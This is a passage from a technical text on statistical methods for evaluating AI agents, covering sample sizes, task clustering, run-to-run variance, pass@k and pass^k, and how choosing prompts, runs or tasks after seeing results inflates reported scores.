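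The benefit of pairing depends on how strongly the two systems' results correlate. In the example the correlation is 0.62. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, puts it between 0.3 and 0.7 for frontier models on popular tests. When the two scores have similar variances, a correlation of 0.5 halves the number of tasks needed:

| Gain from a 60% baseline | Separate samples, tasks per system | Same tasks, correlation 0.5 |
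|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 78 | 40 |
| 10 points | 353 | 177 |
| 5 points | 1,466 | 733 |
| 3 points | 4,121 | 2,061 |

Miller gives a more general formula that separates the choice of tasks from luck within runs:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² · (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B)/δ².

The z values are the 1.96 and 0.84 used above. ω² is the variance across tasks of the difference between the two systems' average scores. σ²_A and σ²_B are the run-to-run variances, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs per task.

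Miller's worked example assumes a gap of three points, no variation between runs and ω² = 1/9. It gives 969 questions, so Miller suggests that new tests have at least 1,000. But ω² should be 1/12, because Miller assumes scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5. This correction reduces the answer to 727. For agents, the assumption of no variation between runs matters far more. With single pass-or-fail runs and the same spread of difficulty, σ²_A and σ²_B are each 1/6 and the formula gives about 3,600 tasks, so a thousand are too few to detect a three-point gap reliably.

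The number of tasks also sets the minimum gap between two systems that can be statistically significant. If two systems disagree on m tasks and the same one wins every time, McNemar's exact test gives p = 2 · (1/2)ᵐ, which is 0.063 for five tasks and 0.031 for six. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) points out that on a test of n tasks, no observed gap smaller than 6/n can therefore be significant at the 0.05 level. For a set of 48 programming tasks from SWE-bench, this minimum is 12.5 points. Real systems also disagree in both directions, and in simulations based on the observed disagreements, 80% power required a true gap of 20.7 points. On AssistantBench, which has 33 tasks, the minimum of 18.2 points is larger than the whole range of observed scores.

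The same arithmetic applies to the tests described earlier. With one run per task, distinguishing two agents requires a difference of at least 12 points on the 50 airline tasks and at least 6.2 points on the 97 banking tasks. The top three agents on the banking table were within one point of each other.

Comparing many systems requires even more tasks. Ten systems form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two of those pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level. Researchers correct for this by requiring smaller p-values. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) tested seven models on the same 87 tasks with and without a new harness, using McNemar's exact test for each model and correcting for the seven comparisons. The harness added between 6 and 15 passes per model. Even before correction, a net gain of six passes is significant only if the harness caused no new failures.

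### Tasks that share a server

In all these formulas, the sample size is the number of independent tasks. Ten tool calls within one task don't count as ten observations, since an early mistake can make the later calls fail. *TerraBench* (2026), a test of agents that work with Earth data, therefore computes its intervals from whole tasks rather than tool steps. Repeated runs of one task aren't independent either. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) ran each of its 37 tasks five times per configuration, averaged the five scores for each task, and based every interval on 37 values instead of 185.

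Different tasks can be related too. If an agent misreads the date format of a calendar server, it may fail every task that uses that calendar. Suppose the tasks are split evenly over a random sample of servers, with m tasks on each, and the results of two tasks on the same server have a correlation of ρ. Each task then overlaps with m − 1 others, and the variance of the average score grows by a factor called the design effect:

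design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 200 tasks on 20 servers and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 · 0.2 = 2.8. The 200 tasks carry as much information as 200/2.8, or about 71, independent ones. At a success rate of 60%, the standard error rises from 3.5 to 5.8 percentage points.

Writing more tasks for the same 20 servers helps very little, because no number of tasks on those servers can give more information than 20/0.2 = 100 independent tasks. Spreading the original 200 tasks over 40 servers already gives as much information as 111 independent tasks, and spreading them over 100 servers gives as much as 167.

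The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and measured values vary widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimated it for two benchmarks. The first consists of school maths problems made by changing the names and numbers in templates. When the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B attempted them, the correlation within a template was 0.74. The second is SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 programming tasks come from 12 code repositories. Across its public submissions, the typical correlation within a repository was about 0.04, and much of that reflected differences in difficulty.

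With those values, the 200 tasks on 20 servers would give as much information as 26 and 150 independent tasks, respectively. Neither benchmark groups its tasks by tool server. Miller reports an intermediate case, a maths test with each question in ten languages, where accounting for the grouping made the standard error 1.88 times as large. That implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same question. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error was 3.05 times as large.

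Miller's clustered standard error estimates the effect directly from the results. It adds a term for every pair of tasks in the same group:

SE²_clustered = SE² + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where s̄ is the average score and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different tasks i and j that share a group. If tasks in a group tend to pass or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows.

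This method needs a reasonable number of groups. Qiu tested a closely related method that resamples whole groups. For 100 maths problems, its 95% intervals contained the true value 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. For 40 programming tasks from only two repositories, they contained it 53% of the time. Ignoring the groups gave worse results for the maths problems, with intervals that contained the true value 51% of the time with 10 templates.

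When a test has few servers, the correlation between tasks on the same server can be estimated from earlier results. Qiu estimated the correlation from separate data and multiplied the width of the ordinary confidence interval by the square root of the design effect, which brought coverage to between 93% and 98%. On SWE-bench, results from three earlier submissions were enough for a good estimate. The correlation differs between systems, so a team should check it again once it has its own results.

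Comparisons between two systems need the same care with task-by-task differences. Suppose that in the example with systems A and B, ten of the 24 tasks that only A passed used one server, and none of the tasks that only B passed used it. The other servers then account for 14 tasks that only A passed and 12 that only B passed. Most of A's six-point lead comes from one server, so a customer who doesn't use that server can conclude little from the lead.

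Whether to make the correction depends on the claim. If a company's agent will only ever use the 20 servers in the test, the test covers the whole population of servers. The company wants to average over the differences between them, so it needs only enough tasks on each server, in proportion to how often customers need it. A developer who says that an agent can use tools in general is treating the 20 servers as a sample, and has to account for the number of servers as well as the number of tasks.

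Real tests don't always divide neatly into groups. The MCP-Atlas request about a research paper and an advertising campaign needed two unrelated data sources, so it belongs to two groups. The τ-bench airline tasks share one policy and one set of tools, so they form a single group for anyone asking about customer service in general. Results from a single group can't be used to estimate how much scores would vary from one company to the next.

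## Differences between repeated runs

An agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, even with the same prompt, tools and starting state. Running each task several times shows how often this happens, but it can't make up for having too few tasks. Before adding more runs, evaluators therefore need to know whether more of the error comes from differences between runs or from the limited number of tasks.

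### Why the same agent behaves differently

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score z for every possible token, and the software around it picks one. Usually the software picks at random, giving token i a probability proportional to

exp(zᵢ/T),

where T is a setting known as the temperature. A lower temperature favours the high-scoring tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the token with the highest score, so in principle every run should be identical.

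Runs at temperature 0 still differ, because computers round the result of each addition, so the total can depend on the order of the additions. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server processes requests from many users together, and the order of the additions inside the model can depend on how many requests arrive at once and how the hardware schedules the work. If two tokens have almost the same score, a rounding difference can decide which one the model picks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, list these causes and add that users can't set a temperature for reasoning models.

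Simulated users add more variation. In τ-bench, the database functions always return the same result for the same call, but a language model writes the customer's messages, so the simulated customer words the same request differently each time. Yao and colleagues wanted this variation because a real agent has to cope with different wordings. It also helped them find faulty tasks. If an instruction didn't name a payment method, the simulated customer might choose a different one on each run, leaving the database in a different final state. They ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked every task the model rarely or never passed.

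A simulated user can also make a mistake that no agent could recover from. For *VitaBench*, Meituan's LongCat team (2025) built 400 tasks in food delivery, shops and travel. The team examined 76 criteria that Claude Opus 4.1 had failed to meet and attributed 9.2% of these failures to the simulated user.

The environment may also change between runs. Web pages change, and a provider can alter the build, load or routing behind a hosted model without changing the model's name. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) fixed the version of every agent they tested but could not control these changes.

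### From one word to a different outcome

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarni Haukur Bjarnason, André Silva and Martin Monperrus asked the model Qwen3-32B to add a method to the `Paginator` class in Django, a web framework. They ran the task twice at temperature 0. The model's reasoning was the same in both runs for the first 93 tokens. Then one run continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code".

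The first tool calls then differed. The first run searched a single file, `django/core/paginator.py`, while the second searched the whole directory `django/core/`. The first run had the right file but inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax. The second read more of the surrounding code, found the right place and passed.

The model computes each token from the earlier tokens and tool results, so a small difference can grow. This pair of runs doesn't prove that the word at token 94 decided the outcome, since the model could have gone wrong later. Testing that would require continuing many runs from each of the two openings.

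Repeated runs normally diverge early. Two runs of DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further on coding tasks, typically diverged at token 5 at the model's usual temperature. Setting the temperature to 0 only delayed the divergence, typically to token 56.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, compared tool calls across repeated runs. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, each attempted 19 office tasks ten times at temperature 1, for a total of 1,140 runs. The tools always returned the same result for the same call, so any differences between runs originated with the model. On a scale where 1 means identical, average similarity was 0.87 for the sequences of tool names but only 0.69 for the arguments.

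Differences in the arguments passed to tools were mostly harmless, such as a search for "alice" instead of "Alice", but differences in the choice of tools were associated with failure. Agents completed 90.2% of runs correctly where the sequences of tools were most alike, compared with 61.2% where they were least alike. Task difficulty may explain part of this gap, since a hard or vague task can make an agent both less consistent and less successful.

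When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time. Yagubyan suggests that a monitor could therefore watch only those steps. But even the hard tasks took three tool calls on average, so most of the opportunities to diverge came early. The figure may not hold for tasks with 30 calls.

### Sixty thousand runs of coding agents

Bjarnason and colleagues made the largest measurement of these differences. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in a software project and unit tests grade the result. They tested three open-weight models, each in two harnesses and at two temperature settings, for a total of twelve configurations. They ran all 500 tasks ten times in each configuration, which produced 60,000 task runs and 1.88 million tool calls.

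The table gives the average score in per cent and, after the ± sign, the standard deviation of the ten scores.

| Model and harness | Usual temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
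| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, and is the better measure because the gap between best and worst tends to widen as runs are added. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single runs of the same agent will differ by three points or more about 16% of the time, so a three-point gain based on one run of each system is weak evidence of a real improvement.

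Setting the temperature to 0 never reduced the spread between runs. It may have increased the spread, but ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. An observed value of 1.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from 1.0 to 2.7. Temperature 0 clearly lowered DeepSWE-preview's scores, by 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other, so a team that uses it to get repeatable results may be measuring a weaker agent. Changing the harness had an even larger effect on Devstral-2, which scored almost 29 points higher with nano-agent than with R2E-Gym.

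Bjarnason and colleagues then calculated how many runs of the whole test each agent needs. For a true difference Δ and a run-to-run standard deviation σ, their formula is

runs per agent = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (σ/Δ)²,

which gives 80% power at the usual 5% level. The columns use the smallest, middle and largest spreads they observed.

| True improvement | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
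|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These models are weaker than today's best models, and the spread between runs shrinks as scores approach 100%. If an agent scores 95% on 500 tasks and its results on different tasks are independent, the standard deviation between runs is at most one point. The gaps between leading agents are also smaller at such high scores.

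### Pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Repeated runs make it possible to report pass@k and pass^k as well as pass@1, the average success rate of single attempts. Pass@k is the average chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the average chance that all k succeed.

Suppose an agent makes m runs at a task and c of them succeed. To estimate pass@k and pass^k, consider every possible group of k runs out of the m. There are C(m, k) such groups. C(m − c, k) of them contain only failures, and C(c, k) contain only successes. This gives

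pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k),

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k)/C(m, k).

An invented example has five tasks with four runs each. For k = 2 there are six pairs of runs per task.

| Task | Passes in 4 runs | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
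| 5 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

On task 3, three of the six pairs of runs contain the one failure, so pass^2 is 0.5. No pair contains two failures, so pass@2 is 1.

Squaring the overall pass rate would give 0.36 for pass^2 instead of 0.50. This is right only if every task has the same chance of success, and here two tasks always pass and one never does. Squaring each task's pass rate and averaging the results gives 0.525, which is closer, but this method tends to overestimate. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that the second method in effect counts some runs twice, and a run counted twice has the same result both times.

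GPT-4o passed about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in a single run (pass^1) and about 25% in all of eight runs (pass^8). If GPT-4o had had a 61% chance of passing each task, pass^8 would have been 2%, so most of the consistent successes came from tasks that it nearly always passed. DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness passed 34.4% of tasks in a single run (pass@1), 52.9% in at least one of five runs (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5).

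The choice of measure depends on what happens after a failure. Pass@k suits tasks where a good attempt can be recognised, such as writing code that has reliable tests. Pass^k is more informative for customer service, because a second attempt does little for a customer whose refund went to the wrong card. Neither can replace pass@1 when comparing two published scores, because pass@k rises with k and pass^k falls.

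Using pass@1, pass@k and pass^k together can show what kind of improvement a developer has made. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training on ThinkingBox, which has about 100 tasks in each of five business settings. Training raised pass@1 in all five settings, by 3.9 to 14.5 points. At pass@5 the overall difference was no longer statistically significant, and at pass@20 the two versions were almost level, while pass^k was higher after training. Training had mostly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve occasionally. Some tasks got worse even though the averages rose. In the banking setting, the pass rate rose on 69 tasks and fell on 28.

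### Variance between tasks and within them

The variance of a single pass-or-fail result has two parts, one from the choice of tasks and one from luck within a run. Call them B, for "between" tasks, and W, for "within" them:

B = Var[p(t)], W = E[p(t)(1 − p(t))], B + W = θ(1 − θ).

Now suppose an evaluator runs each of n tasks m times. For a given task, the average of m independent runs varies around p(t) with variance p(t)(1 − p(t))/m. Over all tasks, that part averages W/m. The probabilities p(t) themselves still vary with variance B, however many runs there are. One task's average therefore has variance B + W/m, and the average over n independently drawn tasks has variance

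(B + W/m)/n.

More tasks reduce both parts, but more runs reduce only the second.

The coding results can be used to estimate B and W. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% in R2E-Gym, and its ten scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. All ten came from the same 500 tasks, so their variance estimates W/500, and W ≈ 500 · 0.015² ≈ 0.11. The total, B + W, is 0.344 · 0.656 ≈ 0.23, so B is also about 0.11. The table shows the resulting standard errors in percentage points.

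| Runs per task | For these 500 tasks | For the population of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.5 |

Running each of the 500 tasks ten times costs ten times as much as running it once and reduces the standard error for the population by only a quarter. Spending the same 5,000 runs on 5,000 different tasks would reduce it to 0.7 points, if that many were available. All the standard errors for the population are somewhat too low, because the 500 tasks come from only 12 code repositories.

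The run counts of 9 and 36 therefore apply only to testing whether a new agent does better on these 500 tasks. Testing whether it would do better on other tasks of the same kind is harder, and how much harder depends on how strongly the two agents' success probabilities are correlated across tasks. With nine runs per task and W at 0.11 for both agents, the power to detect a true gain of two points on the fixed list is about 81%. The power to detect the same gain across all tasks of this kind is 54% if the correlation is 0.9, as it might be after a small change to a prompt, and 22% if it is 0.5. At a correlation of 0.5, the team would need about 2,200 tasks to reach 80% power, even with unlimited runs.

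Treating every run as a new task can hide most of this uncertainty. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each, drawing the tasks' success probabilities evenly between 0 and 1. The average success rate was 48.25%. Pooling all 400 results as if they were independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points. The correct calculation, based on the 20 task averages, gave 7.3 points.

The variance formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Ten runs of a hosted model in one evening may all use the same build. Their spread then doesn't reflect any later change by the provider, and a rival agent tested the following week may have used a different version of the service. Alternating the two agents' runs over the same days makes such a change less likely to bias the comparison.

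### How much other tests vary

*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores varied little between repeated runs. The test, from Apple, has 258 tasks in which an agent must read images and choose among 511 tools. The researchers repeated the whole test three times with two models, using a new simulated user and a new environment each time. The standard deviation was 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6.

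Three runs are too few to establish that. If W were 0.11, as in the coding example, the true standard deviation on 258 tasks would be about 2.1 points, but three runs would still have a standard deviation of 1.21 or less 29% of the time, and 0.70 or less 11% of the time. In the same study, Ma and colleagues had the judge model grade the same Kimi 2.6 transcripts three times, and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.79 points, more than the 0.70 for entirely new runs. The true standard deviation should be larger for new runs, because they include the agent's variation as well as the judge's, so these estimates are rough. The spread is also as large as some gaps on the leaderboard, where Claude Opus 4.5 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.7 points.

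By contrast, *VitaBench* reports that OpenAI's o3 averaged 30.0% over four runs at temperature 0 on the 100 tasks that span several of its domains. Its pass@4 was 61% and its pass^4 was 6%, so it passed 6 tasks every time, failed 39 every time and had mixed results on 55. Those counts imply that W is between 0.14 and 0.17, so a single run's score has a standard deviation of about four points.

The LongCat team decided to use four runs after an experiment with 32. They repeatedly drew k of the 32 runs, averaged them and compared the result with the average of all 32. Going from one run to four cut the mean squared error by 77.5%, and they considered the further gain from eight runs marginal.

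The 77.5% reduction in squared error from averaging four runs instead of one results from the resampling and would be almost the same for any test. If an evaluator draws k runs at random from a set of 32, the mean squared error of their average, measured against the average of all 32, is proportional to (1/k)(1 − k/32). This falls by 77.4% between k = 1 and k = 4, however much the runs differ, so the reduction can't show that four runs are enough. That depends on the size of the remaining error, which for o3 is about two points on this list of tasks. Eight runs would remove more than half of the remaining squared error in the same experiment.

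Measured as W, the three tests can be compared directly, because W doesn't depend on the number of tasks.

| Test | Tasks | Runs | Standard deviation of one score | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, twelve configurations | 500 | 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 points | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| MM-ToolSandBox, two models | 258 | 3 | 0.7 to 1.2 points | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| VitaBench, o3 | 100 | 4 | about 4 points | 0.14 to 0.17 |

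The number of tasks explains much of the apparent disagreement. A score averages over tasks, so lucky and unlucky results on individual tasks largely cancel, especially when there are many tasks. An agent's score can therefore change by only a point between runs even when its results on individual tasks are unpredictable.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested coding agents on just one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. They scored the program by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They ran three agents with two models each, 52 times per combination. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the average scores of the best and worst combinations. When they compared two agents on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28% to 44% of cases. They estimated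 that telling the agents apart would take 39 to 113 runs of each. These figures apply to one task with a continuous score, and no number of runs on it could show which agent is better at other tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues measured the consistency of 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 questions from GAIA, a test for assistants, and 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors. Their consistency index for a task is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of attempts that succeed. It is 1 when all five attempts agree, 0.36 when four succeed and 0.04 when three do. Consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones hadn't reliably improved on both tests. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. High consistency isn't always good, since an agent that fails every time also scores 1.

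This index is W on another scale, because (2p̂ − 1)² equals 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂). W is small when an agent nearly always passes some tasks and nearly always fails the rest, and large when it passes many tasks on some runs but fails them on others. W therefore depends on how difficult the tasks are relative to the agent's ability. The newer models in MM-ToolSandBox may really be steadier on its tasks than o3 was on VitaBench's, but the findings of Rabanser and colleagues give little reason to attribute this to the models being newer.

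An evaluator can't safely reuse a value of W from another test, but can estimate it with only two runs per task. Two runs of a task disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so W is half the share of tasks on which they disagree. If the runs disagree on 44 tasks out of 200, W is about 0.11, with a standard error of about 0.015. This estimate uses the result of every task, so it is far more precise than one based on the standard deviation of two or three overall scores.

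## Choosing examples, prompts and runs after seeing results

The calculations so far assume that nobody selected results based on their scores. In practice, the people building an agent have often seen the scores when they decide which transcripts to show, which tasks to keep, and which prompt, harness or run to report. Each of these choices can raise the published score even when everyone acts in good faith.

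### Transcripts and tasks

Suppose an agent succeeds in a share θ of its runs, and an author prints each success with probability a and each failure with probability b. The share of successes among the printed transcripts is then

θa / (θa + (1 − θ)b).

If an agent succeeds in 50% of its runs and the author is three times as likely to print a success as a failure, 75% of the printed transcripts will be successes. The author may not intend this. A successful run often makes a clearer example, while a run that ends in a timeout can look like a technical fault that isn't worth showing. The distortion can be extreme with a single example, since an agent that succeeds in 10% of its runs has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20. Authors can avoid the problem by picking transcripts at random and stating how many runs they picked from.

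Removing tasks has a similar effect. In an invented example, an agent passes 70 of 100 tasks. Its developers read the 30 failures, decide that six of those tasks are unfair and delete them, which raises the score to 70/94, or 74.5%. All six may be faulty, but nobody read the 70 passes, and some of those tasks may have faults that let a wrong answer through. In a fair check, people review both passes and failures, preferably without knowing which is which, and then rescore every system on the same list of tasks.

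### The best of twenty prompts

Developers usually try several prompts and report the highest score. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, calculate how high that score would be if the prompts' scores differed only by chance.

Take t systems that guess, each with probability p of getting any one of n tasks right. Let F(k) be the binomial probability that one system gets at most k tasks right. The best of the t systems gets at most k right only if all of them do, which has probability F(k)ᵗ if they guess independently. The probability that the best gets exactly k right is therefore F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ, and its expected score is

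(1/n) · Σ k · [F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ], summed over k from 0 to n.

Yauney and Mimno call this the expected maximum random baseline. The formula also applies when the model isn't guessing, as long as all the prompts have the same true success rate p.

If 20 prompts each have a true pass rate of 50% and are each tried once on 20 tasks, any one prompt has a 94.2% chance of passing 13 tasks or fewer. The chance that all 20 prompts do so is 0.942²⁰, or about 30%, so the best prompt passes at least 14 tasks about 70% of the time. The best score averages 70.6%. A developer who saw only the best score would think the prompt had added about 20 points.

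The excess shrinks as the number of tasks grows:

| Tasks | Best of 5 prompts | Best of 20 prompts | Chosen prompt on fresh tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 63% | 71% | 50% |
| 50 | 58% | 63% | 50% |
| 100 | 56% | 59% | 50% |
| 200 | 54% | 57% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 53% | 50% |

Suppose several prompts have the same true success rate p, and a report gives only the highest score after testing each prompt on n tasks. If the scores are independent and n is not very small, the reported score will exceed p by an average of about c · √(p(1 − p)/n), where c is 1.16 for five prompts and 1.87 for 20. On fresh tasks, the chosen prompt will score p on average, because it wasn't selected using those results.

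A model tends to pass the same easy tasks and fail the same hard ones whichever real prompt it is given, so chance produces smaller differences between the prompts' scores. If the results of any two prompts have a correlation of 0.5, the excess is about 0.71 times as large, or 15 points instead of 21 in the example with 20 tasks.

Prompts also differ in quality, so trying several makes sense. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) cites a study of 53 tasks in which formatting changes that kept a prompt's meaning changed accuracy by a median of 7.5 points. The prompt with the highest score is probably better than average, but luck probably also raised its score on the tasks used to choose it, and that luck does not carry over to fresh tasks. The same applies to choosing a turn limit, a parser or any other part of the harness. The number t has to include every variant whose score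 the team looked at, including those it abandoned.

Yauney and Mimno tested how often this baseline changes a conclusion. They gave six small language models 16 text-classification tasks and tried up to 200 prompts with different worked examples. In 255 of 288 experiments, the best prompt beat the ordinary chance level. In 56 of those (22%), it did not beat the expected best score from an equal number of random guessers. The models were weak and the tasks hard, which makes such reversals more likely. They also reanalysed another group's published results, which used only ten prompts per task, and found reversals in 3% to 6% of cases.

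Readers can apply the correction only if they know t, the number of times a paper used its validation set (the examples for choosing between prompts). Yauney and Mimno looked at 20 randomly chosen papers from a 2023 conference. Three explicitly reported the best of several prompts, and only one of those gave t.

### Reruns and lucky runs

Developers can also select runs without meaning to, by repeating only the ones that went wrong. Suppose a team blames some failures on a network fault, runs those tasks again and counts the second result. If it did this for every failure, a task would pass whenever either of two attempts succeeded, so the published score would be pass@2 instead of pass@1. The difference between them is

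E[1 − (1 − p(t))²] − E[p(t)] = E[p(t)(1 − p(t))] = W,

which is the within-task variance. With W at 0.11, as in the coding example, rerunning every failure once adds 11 points, and rerunning a randomly chosen fifth of the failures adds 2.2. A real network fault justifies repeating runs, but the team should repeat every run from the affected period, including the successes.

Reporting the best of several complete runs usually inflates the score less. If the scores of complete runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of five is about 1.7 points too high on average. The inflation can be much larger when the evaluation has only a handful of tasks.

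Jarmak describes such a case from her tool CodeProbe, which makes coding tasks from changes that developers have merged into a repository. On one family of five tasks, one configuration led another by an average of 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1. A single task, on which it led by 0.300, accounted for more than the whole average lead, and the other four slightly favoured the other configuration overall. When Jarmak ran both configurations three more times, the average lead fell to 0.0035, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074. Both configurations scored 0.800 every time on the task that had produced the original lead.

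The original gap came from one unusually low score for the weaker configuration. Nobody had picked that run out of several, but a large gap is more likely than a small one to be noticed and reported. Repeating the comparison before announcing it takes little effort and guards against this. As Jarmak notes, the result applies only to these five tasks.

### Rerunning published agents

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) reran the published coding agents LATS, LDB and Reflexion on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Each agent writes a program, runs it on example tests and revises it if it fails. Kapoor and colleagues ran each version five times.

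| System | Published score | Average of five reruns | Range of the reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATS with GPT-4 | 94.4% | 88.0% | 82.3% to 91.5% |
| LATS with GPT-3.5 | 83.8% | 80.4% | 78.7% to 83.5% |
| LDB, starting from Reflexion's programs | 95.1% | 88.9% | 86.6% to 91.5% |
| LDB, starting from GPT-4's programs | 89.6% | 91.0% | 89.0% to 92.1% |
| LDB with GPT-3.5 only | 82.9% | 80.2% | 78.7% to 82.9% |
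| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 91.0% | 87.8% | 86.0% to 90.9% |
| GPT-4 without an agent | 75.0% | 89.6% | 87.8% to 90.9% |

Four of the six published agent scores were higher than the best of five reruns, and a fifth equalled it. If each published score came from one more run of the same kind, it would beat all five reruns about one time in six. With six independent agents, four or more would do so only about 1% of the time. These agents share models and code, so the true probability is somewhat different, but ordinary run-to-run variation is a poor explanation for the higher published scores.

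This doesn't prove that anyone picked the best run, because Kapoor and colleagues found other causes. They mostly blame the lack of a standard way to test agents on HumanEval. Three HumanEval problems lack the example tests that these agents need. Reflexion's developers dropped those three, and LATS's developers dropped them and one more that had caused an execution error. Neither paper mentioned the removals. Even if the agents would have failed every removed problem, the removals added at most 1.7 points to Reflexion's score and 2.3 to the higher LATS score. A faulty check that ran some programs on only part of the official tests had a larger effect on LATS, adding about three points.

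The largest discrepancy was in the baseline. The paper that introduced LDB reported 75.0% for GPT-4 alone, which put LDB's best version 20 points ahead. In the reruns, GPT-4 alone averaged 89.6%, slightly above that version of LDB at 88.9%. Kapoor and colleagues don't say why the published baseline was so low. But researchers often put less effort into baselines than into new agents, and that difference alone can produce a gap. For example, a team might run 20 variants of its own agent on 200 tasks and report the best result, but run a rival agent only once. If all of them have a true success rate of 60% and the results are independent, the team's agent will lead by about 6.5 points on average.

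Kapoor and colleagues also examined STeP, then the top agent on WebArena. Its developers had removed eight of the 812 tasks for unclear reasons, which could have changed its 35.8% score by less than one percentage point. WebArena's copy of Reddit limited how often users could post, which affected 30 of the 129 Reddit tasks. In one logged run, this limit blocked the agent's post, but the evaluation still recorded a success.

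### What repeated use does to a held-out set

A held-out set can become a less reliable test even if developers never read its tasks. When they use its score to decide what to change next, their choices bring information about the set into the system.

The damage is limited if developers fix all their variants in advance. For k variants and n independent tasks, the probability that any score is wrong by more than ε is at most 2k · exp(−2ε²n), so the worst error grows only as √((log k)/n). But if developers use earlier scores to build later variants, the error can grow as √(k/n).

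*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates the difference with an attack on a competition leaderboard. Contestants predict thousands of hidden yes-or-no labels, and the leaderboard shows how many they got right. The attacker submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. With 4,000 labels and 400 random submissions, the best single submission scores about 52%. The majority vote scores about 57%, because each submission kept matches the hidden labels slightly more often than chance and the vote adds up these small advantages. The majority vote still scores 50% on labels the leaderboard doesn't use.

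Developers who keep every prompt change that raises the held-out score are doing something similar without meaning to. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an ordinary case of this using random data with 10,000 variables and random labels, so no method could have a true accuracy above 50%. The simulated analyst used 10,000 examples for training and another 10,000 as a held-out set, kept variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out set. Picking the best of 20 systems that guess at random on 10,000 examples would have added less than one point to the score.

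As a remedy, Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout. Software called Thresholdout stands between the analyst and the held-out set and follows these steps:

1. It compares a system's score on the development data with its score on the held-out data.
2. If the two are close, it returns only the development score, so the analyst learns nothing except that they agree.
3. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
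4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.
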